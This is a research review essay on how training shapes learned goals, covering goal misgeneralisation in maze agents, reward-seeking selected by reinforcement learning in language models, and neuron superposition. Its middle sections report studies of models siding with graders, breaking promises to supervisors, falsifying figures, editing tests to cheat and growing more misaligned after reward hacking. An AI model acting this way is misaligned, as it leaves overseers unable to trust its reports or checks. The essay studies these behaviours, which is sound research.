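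The CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end rather than simply to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. One training run had thus produced two different substitutes for the intended goal. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that the internal state of such agents does not represent the coin at all.

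Running right doesn't require recognising a coin, so it is plausibly the simpler goal, but Langosco and colleagues did not measure the complexity of either goal. Their results also suggest that an agent may learn the wrong goal because it can achieve that goal often. In a game where only opening chests earned reward, and each chest used up a key, they trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. They suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn partly because the agent could do it more often than it could earn reward.

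### Yellow lines and yellow gems

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which matches the bias towards colour over shape in image classifiers.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found a more specific explanation. The agents received each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line with either. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. An agent that relied on the green grid would go to a green line because of its colour, although it would seem to choose by shape.

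The agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels. The red and green grids are about equally simple to use, so a simplicity bias gives little reason to expect an agent to use one rather than the other. The explanation is incomplete, however, because an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

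### Preferences in new mazes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how such preferences develop when training has more than one stage. The agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching an object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. The object had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring), giving 12 combinations.

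The researchers trained one agent on each combination, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal. This produced 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in total. For testing, they added a new colour and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each pair was one test environment, in which every agent played 100 mazes. They counted an agent as preferring the object it reached first more often.

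Training had never required an agent to choose between two rewarded objects, so its choices could have been inconsistent. To check, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and assumed that the difference between two scores determined how often the agent chose one object over the other. Across 298 agents, scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining comparisons, excluding near-ties. Of these agents, 190 had trained with an unrewarded object in the maze. The preferences were therefore consistent, but the agents may not have represented goals explicitly, since a network that simply moves towards whatever most strongly activates its object detectors would also rank objects consistently.

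Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, but this depended on the specific shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the first could partly block learning of the second. After training on a red cross, an agent that had first learned to pursue a different red object had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

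### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training changes them:

1. **Describe the object.** A list φ has a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape, and a 0 for each of the other eight features.
2. **Calculate its value.** The value is v = φ · Sw, where w holds the ten hidden numbers. The table S, which is the same for all agents, controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others.
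3. **Turn the value into behaviour.** The probability of reaching an object that is alone in the maze is p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).
4. **Simulate training.** Small steps change w to increase p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The second term keeps p below 1, since real agents don't always reach their goal. A second stage starts from the w that the first one produced.
5. **Fit the model.** An outer loop adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w, 57 numbers in all, until the predicted choices are as close as possible to those of the real agents.

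The slope of the quantity in step 4 with respect to p is 1 − τv, so learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. Training on one object changes the feature values in fixed proportions, given by SSᵀφ. With the published values of S and τ, and all feature values starting at zero for simplicity, the model predicts the following values after training to completion:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
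| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

After the first stage, the red cross has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, mostly because it is red. Its value only has to rise by 0.83 to reach the stopping point of 1.43, so "cross" gains much less than it would if training started from scratch. This is the blocking effect, and it resembles gradient starvation. "Diamond" keeps nearly all its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it, which explains why early goals persist.

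A version of the predictive model fitted only to one-stage agents predicted the choices of two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing that all outcomes were equally likely. A version that considered only the last stage had an error of 0.264, and one that treated both stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.202. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing which goals an agent had trained on, rather than their order.

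The researchers trained only one agent on each sequence, and all the agents had the same architecture and learning algorithm. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone can change an agent's preference, so the averages across many agents are more reliable than the result from any single agent.

### Salient and simple

Brown and Young describe the features that most influence an agent's choices as salient. The most salient feature is not always the simplest. Shape influenced their agents more than colour did, even though Scimeca and colleagues found colour much simpler than shape when they measured simplicity by the size of the network needed to learn a cue.

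The details of the mazes may explain the difference. In Scimeca and colleagues' pictures, objects varied in size, orientation and position. The mazes drew each shape as a small pattern aligned to a grid, so a single filter in the network's first layer could partly match it wherever it appeared. Colour also did little to distinguish black objects from the walls, which were black. Shape may therefore have been fairly simple for these networks to detect in the mazes. If so, the idea that goals follow simple cues could still hold, but only if researchers measure simplicity for a particular network and input.

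*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, which is roughly how easily a network can use it. Image classifiers and other networks sometimes relied on a more available feature over a more predictive one. Salience is similar to availability, but Brown and Young estimated it from the agents' choices. Their estimates can be used to predict what new agents will do, but they don't explain why a feature is salient.

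The evidence from these games therefore suggests that agents tend to learn goals based on cues their network picks up quickly, and that chance can decide between cues that are about equally easy to learn. This is a weaker claim than "agents learn the simplest goal". Some arguments about schemers rely on a goal having a short verbal description, but that may be a poor guide to how quickly a network would learn the goal.

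### Changing the objective

The experiments above all trained agents to earn as much reward as possible on average. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compared this objective with one based on regret, the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally. If V(π; θ) is the expected reward of behaviour π in level θ, the two objectives are:

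maximum expected reward: max over π of the average of V(π; θ)

minimax regret: min over π of max over θ of [V*(θ) − V(π; θ)]

V*(θ) is the best expected reward possible in that level. Minimax regret training is meant to minimize the agent's worst shortfall from that reward, so an adversary looks for levels where the agent falls far short of it.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and a mouse's cheese is in the corner in all but a fraction α of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner falls short of the best average reward by at most α. Training is never perfect, so suppose it can stop at any mouse whose average reward is within ε of the best. The first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, training could stop at a mouse that pursues the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction β of levels after training, and going to the corner can lose more than C in reward in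 each of those, such a mouse can fall short of the best average by more than βC.

The second theorem proves that minimax regret rules this out. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally everywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in every level, and so at most ε on any mixture of levels. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.9, maximising expected reward permits a loss of more than 0.9 after training, whereas minimax regret permits at most 0.02.

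The first theorem covers what training could produce but not which outcomes inductive bias makes likely, so the researchers also trained agents in three grid worlds. Ordinary training drew levels at random, while the regret-based methods replayed levels with high estimated regret. One of these methods, ACCEL, also edited levels to create similar ones.

- **Cheese in the corner.** Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods needed 1% or less.
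- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese was usually on a dish, which the agent could pursue instead. Ordinary training worked once the two were apart in about 1% of levels, and regret-based methods worked with fewer.
- **Keys and chests.** Ordinary training again needed about 10% of levels to have more keys than chests. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the best score seen so far, because agents rarely got a high score by chance in levels with few chests.

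When the researchers gave ACCEL the true best score for each level, it avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three worlds, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. Good estimates of regret are therefore important. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed an estimate that better identifies challenging levels.

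This is the most direct evidence that the objective can change which goal an agent learns, since the network and its update rule stayed the same. But the objective worked by changing the data. In most cases, the adversary increased the share of levels in which the wrong goal earned less, so training was no longer ambiguous between the goals. Minimax regret can favour the right goal only if some available levels distinguish the goals and the reward in those rare levels is correct.

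### Small agents that plan

An agent that runs to the right need not represent a goal or make a plan, and Langosco and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a learned planning process. Behaviour alone is weak evidence either way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can miss its target in a maze while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about where things are.

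Some small networks do plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found internal plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, although its designers gave it no way to simulate the game. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of how the network plans. It stores future moves as activity on a map of the puzzle and extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a path and removes it, and the strongest remaining path suppresses the others. Erasing the memory of the parts that store plans cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other parts.

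This network learned a goal that differs slightly from its reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the activity that represents a path does not reflect the path's length. The network usually takes short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Its tendency to take short paths is thus part of how it plans, not a separate goal that training could replace. This is some evidence against the assumption that a model's goal and its planning ability are separate, although one small network is only weak evidence about how large models work.

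Researchers can use agents of this size to find out which cues training favours and to compare an agent's internal plan with the reward that produced it. These agents can't show whether training favours schemers or reward-seekers, because nothing in these games gives an agent the concept of training or a reason to care about what happens after an episode ends.

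## Which motives reinforcement learning selects in language models

Unlike the maze agents, a large language model can use information about training and grading to reason about its own reward. Developers first train the model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Two responses can earn the same score even if one comes from trying to solve the user's problem and the other from trying to satisfy the grader. Which kind of reasoning becomes more common depends on how common each kind is at the start of reinforcement learning and how much reward it earns.

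### How reward changes the frequency of a trait

A trait here is any measurable property of a response, or of the model's internal activity while it writes one. Suppose 10% of responses show a trait and earn 0.7 on average, while the rest earn 0.5. If training weights each response by its reward, the trait's new share is

(0.10 × 0.7) / (0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.07 / 0.52 ≈ 13.5%

The general rule takes only a few steps to derive. Let s be 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for any other, and let ω be the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. The average of ω must be 1, because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. So the change in the trait's share is

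E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

In the example, ω is the reward divided by its average of 0.52. The covariance of reward and trait is 0.07 − 0.52 × 0.10 = 0.018, and dividing this by 0.52 gives the rise of about 3.5 percentage points.

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derived it for reinforcement learning on language models. This version has a second term, E[ωΔs], for cases where the same response gets a different trait score after the update. The term is zero for traits visible in the text, but it can matter for internal traits because a network may start to represent the same concept differently.

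Small advantages compound. In the example, each round multiplies the odds of the trait by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the trait passes 50% in the seventh round. A trait that starts in one response in 10,000 takes 28 rounds to reach that point. Selection cannot spread a trait that never appears. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such dynamics as "rich-get-richer" and studies how a model's traits before reinforcement learning affect what it learns.

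Real training adjusts the model's weights rather than simply multiplying probabilities by reward. GRPO, a common method, bases the adjustment on how each response's reward compares with those of other responses to the same prompt. The Price equation still applies, because ω can be measured directly as a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before.

### Traits that the reward does not target

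The covariance can be positive even if the grader doesn't score the trait, as long as the trait tends to occur in responses that score well. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. To test it, they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right in 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the training questions, depending on the run.

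The researchers then changed one wrong hint to another and checked whether the model's answer changed too. Of the three runs at each level of hint accuracy, one at 50%, two at 75% and two at 90% ended up following almost every wrong hint, while no run with less accurate hints did. A model trained and tested without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly, so following a hint that was right half the time was far from the best strategy available.

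The Price equation suggests why some runs still settled on following the hint. Suppose a model gets 40% of the sums right by itself early in training. Following a hint that is right 50% of the time then gets more reward than calculating, so the model follows hints more often. If the model learns arithmetic first, calculating gets more reward. This would explain why runs with the same hint accuracy ended differently. The runs that settled on the hint resemble the image classifiers that relied on an easy cue and never learned a more accurate one.

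In November 2026, Soubki and colleagues also tested the equation on internal features. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on arithmetic word problems and read its features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activity using a few features from a learned set, in this case of 32,768. They followed 15 features: the five most positively correlated with reward at the start, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers after the one they were reading, so each response's feature scores stayed fixed.

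Over 20 updates, the changes calculated from the covariance closely matched those measured in fresh responses, with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. Features that began with a positive correlation generally became more active, and those that began with a negative correlation generally became less active. Most features' activity levelled off after three to five updates, although the model's accuracy continued to improve.

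The close match is less surprising than it looks because the equation is true by definition and calculating ω requires the updated model. The experiment mainly confirms that a limited sample of responses is enough to estimate the covariance. Soubki and colleagues describe the method as accounting, not forecasting. A feature's correlation with reward before training was more useful for prediction, since it indicated which direction the feature would move, though not how far. The experiment also froze the earlier layers, so it did not test the harder case in which the features themselves change, as they may in ordinary training.

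### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Some researchers propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader will reward could help with nearly every task, while a habit such as "run the unit tests before answering" helps with only some.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps, divided equally among M kinds of task. Each step on a task raises the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of a habit specific to that task by 0.05, and each step on any task raises the log-odds of a general strategy by 0.005. By the end, each specific habit has gained 50/M and the general strategy has gained 5. If they start equally common, the general strategy ends up more common than the specific habits if there are more than ten kinds of task. If the log-odds of each specific habit start 4 higher,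 which makes its odds about 55 times higher, there must be more than 50 kinds of task for the general strategy to end up more common.

*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a more detailed toy model. In it, a language model either uses reward-seeking reasoning in a response or doesn't, and has a separate skill level for each approach. Skill grows faster in whichever approach the language model uses more, and practice on one task can improve skill on similar ones. With a single task, reward-seeking can win either by earning more reward from the start or by starting equal and improving faster.

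With many tasks, the outcome also depends on how well each approach transfers. In the simulations, reward-seeking became more likely as the tasks became more varied, if it had an initial advantage on average and transferred at least as well as task-specific skills. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be for it to prevail. The boundary between the two outcomes was nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

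These results depend on strong assumptions. The toy model treats reward-seeking as a single trait and assumes that improving at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. In practice, a reward-seeker that has guessed what the grader wants still has to write the program or solve the equation. One commenter objected that if reward-seeking depends on these ordinary skills, training may be more effective if it improves them directly. Arithmetic and careful reasoning also work across many tasks, so a preference for general strategies does not by itself favour reward-seeking.

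Redwood Research argues that reward-seekers have no special advantage over other fitness-seekers, and that some training techniques could make an aligned motive score almost as well. One is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that an otherwise unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so the behaviour no longer conflicts with following instructions. If the grader accurately rewards what users want, "do what the user wants" also works everywhere.

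Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of it on several training pipelines. The framework is meant to let researchers use measurements to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

The hypothesis about varied training matters because developers already train on many kinds of task. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run with over 100 million task attempts, with training in software engineering, mathematics, web search and professional work, among other areas. A direct test would give copies of one model equal amounts of training on narrower or broader sets of tasks, then measure reward-seeking in each. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments of this kind, in which researchers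 would first make reward-seeking more common and more useful so that a small run could amplify it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing models' beliefs about the grader and observing whether the models' behaviour changed to match. Good behaviour in training does not show whether a model is a reward-seeker, and stating a grader's preference in the prompt doesn't help much, since the model may recognise this as a test.

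They did this by training models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and calculated

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

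where R is how often the copy's code has style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict is essential. In early trials with only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so a shift in style could have come from a wish to please users.

The team applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They used three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. The team tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

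On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to the invented documents, since that should have shifted those gaps too. The increase was clear for short programming problems, but small and uncertain for two of the other three main sets of tasks.

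A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its work only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

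| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was therefore very honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and an ordinary honesty test in that condition would have made it look safer than the early checkpoint. A similar pattern appeared when the checkpoints could either report figures honestly or falsify them.

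Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose motives they knew more about. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified the right party, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They then tested two models that had learned, in training by Redwood Research, to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short programs, that training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 points to 86 for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5.

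This is the best available evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model's behaviour depend more on what it thinks is rewarded. But it comes from a single run, and it does not identify the model's final aim, because a model scheming towards some other goal would also follow the grader's preferences. The experiment also did not vary the diversity of the training, so the increase is consistent with the prediction about diverse training but doesn't test it.

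### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the model did not show it.

One possible reason is that the method missed reward-seeking that was there. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the measurements became reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous. A model may learn the invented facts well enough to answer questions about them but not recall them while writing code. The documents must also describe parties the model recognises, which is easier when an OpenAI model reads about OpenAI's grader and leadership.

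The training itself may also explain the difference. o3 and Olmo 3 began with different habits, and reinforcement learning can only amplify reasoning that already occurs sometimes. Their tasks also differed, and thinking about the grader may have increased reward more on o3's tasks. The length of training could matter too. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two Olmo models with 32 billion parameters, identical except that one received about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The model trained longer mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be in a test. A model that thinks more about how it is being judged has more opportunity to act on those thoughts, although awareness of tests is not itself reward-seeking.

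Reward can have harmful effects on Olmo models too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was among the most misaligned in its experiments after the model learned to exploit flaws in its grading. The null result is therefore better evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always produces detectable reward-seeking than against the result for o3. Confirming that the models recall the documents while they work, then repeating the measurement on several checkpoints of a longer Olmo run, would help distinguish between the explanations.

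### Training that spreads good traits

If reinforcement learning selects any trait that goes with high reward, developers can also use it to strengthen traits they want. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2026 by rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction in situations from areas such as health, science and education. They then tested the models on more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. The training improved results on over 80% of them, compared with a baseline that used the same amount of computing power.

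Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate this with open models and their own data, because OpenAI had not published its training situations. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. The model improved in areas the training had not covered and on general alignment benchmarks. It also became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker in other models they tried. They suggest that their artificial training data may not have been good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

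These studies show that broad training can spread good behaviour well beyond its examples, but whether it also spreads good motives is less certain. A model that seeks reward has a reason to do well on an alignment benchmark it recognises, and training on truthfulness might only teach it that graders reward truthful answers. As the experiment with o3 suggests, researchers could check this by taking a model trained on beneficial traits, changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and seeing whether it stays truthful.

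Anthropic's work offers some evidence about which kinds of training carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training them on stories of AIs behaving well, and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

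The last comparison is the most informative because a model can learn to behave well in situations that resemble a particular test without changing much elsewhere, which makes a better score on that test weak evidence of a better motive. Giving advice about a dilemma is a different task from facing it, and the model could not have learned to do it just by picking up a habit that works only in the test. The variety of situations and reasons in the data may therefore matter more than how closely they match the behaviour that developers want to fix.

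### Emergent misalignment

Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues produced it without reinforcement learning, by training their models to imitate examples.

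According to Soubki and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to exploit flaws in their grading also began to misbehave more broadly. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting can partly prevent this, although models trained this way may still generalise in undesirable ways.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied models with emergent misalignment and found a direction in one model's internal activity that was associated with its misbehaviour. Removing this direction also reduced misbehaviour in other versions of the same base model, including versions trained on different harmful data. Different kinds of narrow training apparently strengthened much the same internal feature.

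A simplicity bias could explain why bad behaviour learned in one kind of task spreads to others. If a model already has a general feature for acting badly, strengthening it may take a smaller change to the weights than learning to act badly only in that kind of task. The training examples do not distinguish between the two, just as pictures of red squares do not distinguish colour from shape. If this explanation is right, adding examples of good behaviour on other topics should make the general feature less useful, and could lead the model to learn to act badly only in the original kind of task.

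## Whether training makes individual neurons readable

The feature that Soligo, Turner and colleagues linked to misbehaviour was a direction in a model's activity, usually a weighted combination of many neurons. It would be simpler to read a network one neuron at a time, by collecting the inputs that activate each neuron and describing what they have in common. This works only if most neurons represent one thing, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Training can affect the answer, because the data, architecture and regularisers all influence how many features a network stores and how it divides them among its neurons.

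### Five features in two dimensions

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a network small enough to draw. The network receives a list x of five feature values, compresses it into two numbers, h = Wx, and tries to rebuild the original list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is an arrow in a plane, and its direction represents one feature. On each example, every feature is either absent (zero) or takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features are more important, so errors on them count for more. What the network learned depended on how often the features were absent:

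- **Never absent.** The network stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three.
- **Absent 80% of the time.** It stored the four most important features as two pairs of opposite arrows and ignored the fifth.
- **Absent 90% of the time.** It stored all five as a pentagon.

Suppose the arrows have length 1 and only one feature is present, with a value of 1. The network's output for any other feature, before the bias b and the ReLU, is the cosine of the angle between the two features' arrows. This is 0 for arrows at a right angle and −1 for opposite arrows, which the ReLU turns into 0. Four features therefore fit into two dimensions without interference if at most one is present at a time. In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, so each feature adds about 0.31 to its neighbours' outputs. The network reduces this with a slightly negative b, which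 cuts off small outputs. A version without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, because negative interference then causes errors too.

The case of two equally important features sharing one dimension, each present with probability p, shows why a network packs rare features more tightly. If the network stores one feature and always outputs the average for the other, its expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are present, and its expected squared error is p²/3, which is lower when p is small.

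| How often each feature is present | Error from ignoring one | Error from sharing the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better once p is below 4/7. Making rare features ten times rarer cuts the error from ignoring one by a factor of about ten, but the error from sharing by a factor of a hundred.

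This applies when all the features are rare, but a feature that is much rarer than the others may not be stored at all. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five equally important features rarer, the other arrows moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. The network tended to put features that always occur together at right angles, where they don't interfere, and features that never occur together in opposite directions.

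The strongest argument that large networks do the same is that they have many rare things to represent. Very few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, for example, but a model that recognises those references will predict the text better. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a language model must also represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. They found strong superposition in four families of open language models.

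Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions only if those features are rarely active. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of dimensions in small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, tasks in which most features are probably active on every input. The transformers never stored more features than they had dimensions, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed more dimensions.

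### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several features, without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, A and B. If the first neuron's activity is A + B and the second's is A − B, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features' directions are at right angles and don't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by how much features' directions overlap and whether a decoder can still recover each feature, rather than by what individual neurons respond to. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* also describes the possibilities that a network represents features nonlinearly or that its activity doesn't divide into separate features at all.

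The right tool for recovering features depends on whether they are only rotated or share dimensions. A linear probe can exactly recover features that are only rotated, as in the example with A and B. Shi and colleagues note that when two rare features share one dimension, a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly.

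### The case that neurons are already readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons already have one main function and that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence.

Much of the evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit that shows a feature being stored and recovered this way.

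InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed to be full of arbitrary mixtures, and almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Afterwards, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If this result holds up, architecture strongly affects how readable neurons are.

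Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons to represent each one separately, these neurons should instead have been the most confusing. This is some of the best evidence against the older view, though it comes from image classifiers with a fixed set of classes, which may need far fewer rare features than language models do.

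For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Earlier studies had found far fewer readable neurons. By Cammarata's account, a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

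Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron learns to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron was responding to unrelated things.

Counting poles makes neurons look cleaner than counting whole neurons does. In the toy model, two opposite arrows can lie along one neuron, so that positive activity represents one feature and negative activity another. Such a neuron is polysemantic even though each of its poles has one job. The 90% figure is therefore compatible with the mildest form of packing that Elhage and colleagues described. The figure also depends on how much weak activity to include and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the whole argument as a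 working hypothesis.

### Tests on language models

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) took more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activity increased prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one role that mattered far more than the others, though some were polysemantic.

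Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. These tests are more convincing than a person's judgement that a neuron looks coherent, because a vague or wrong description would fail them.

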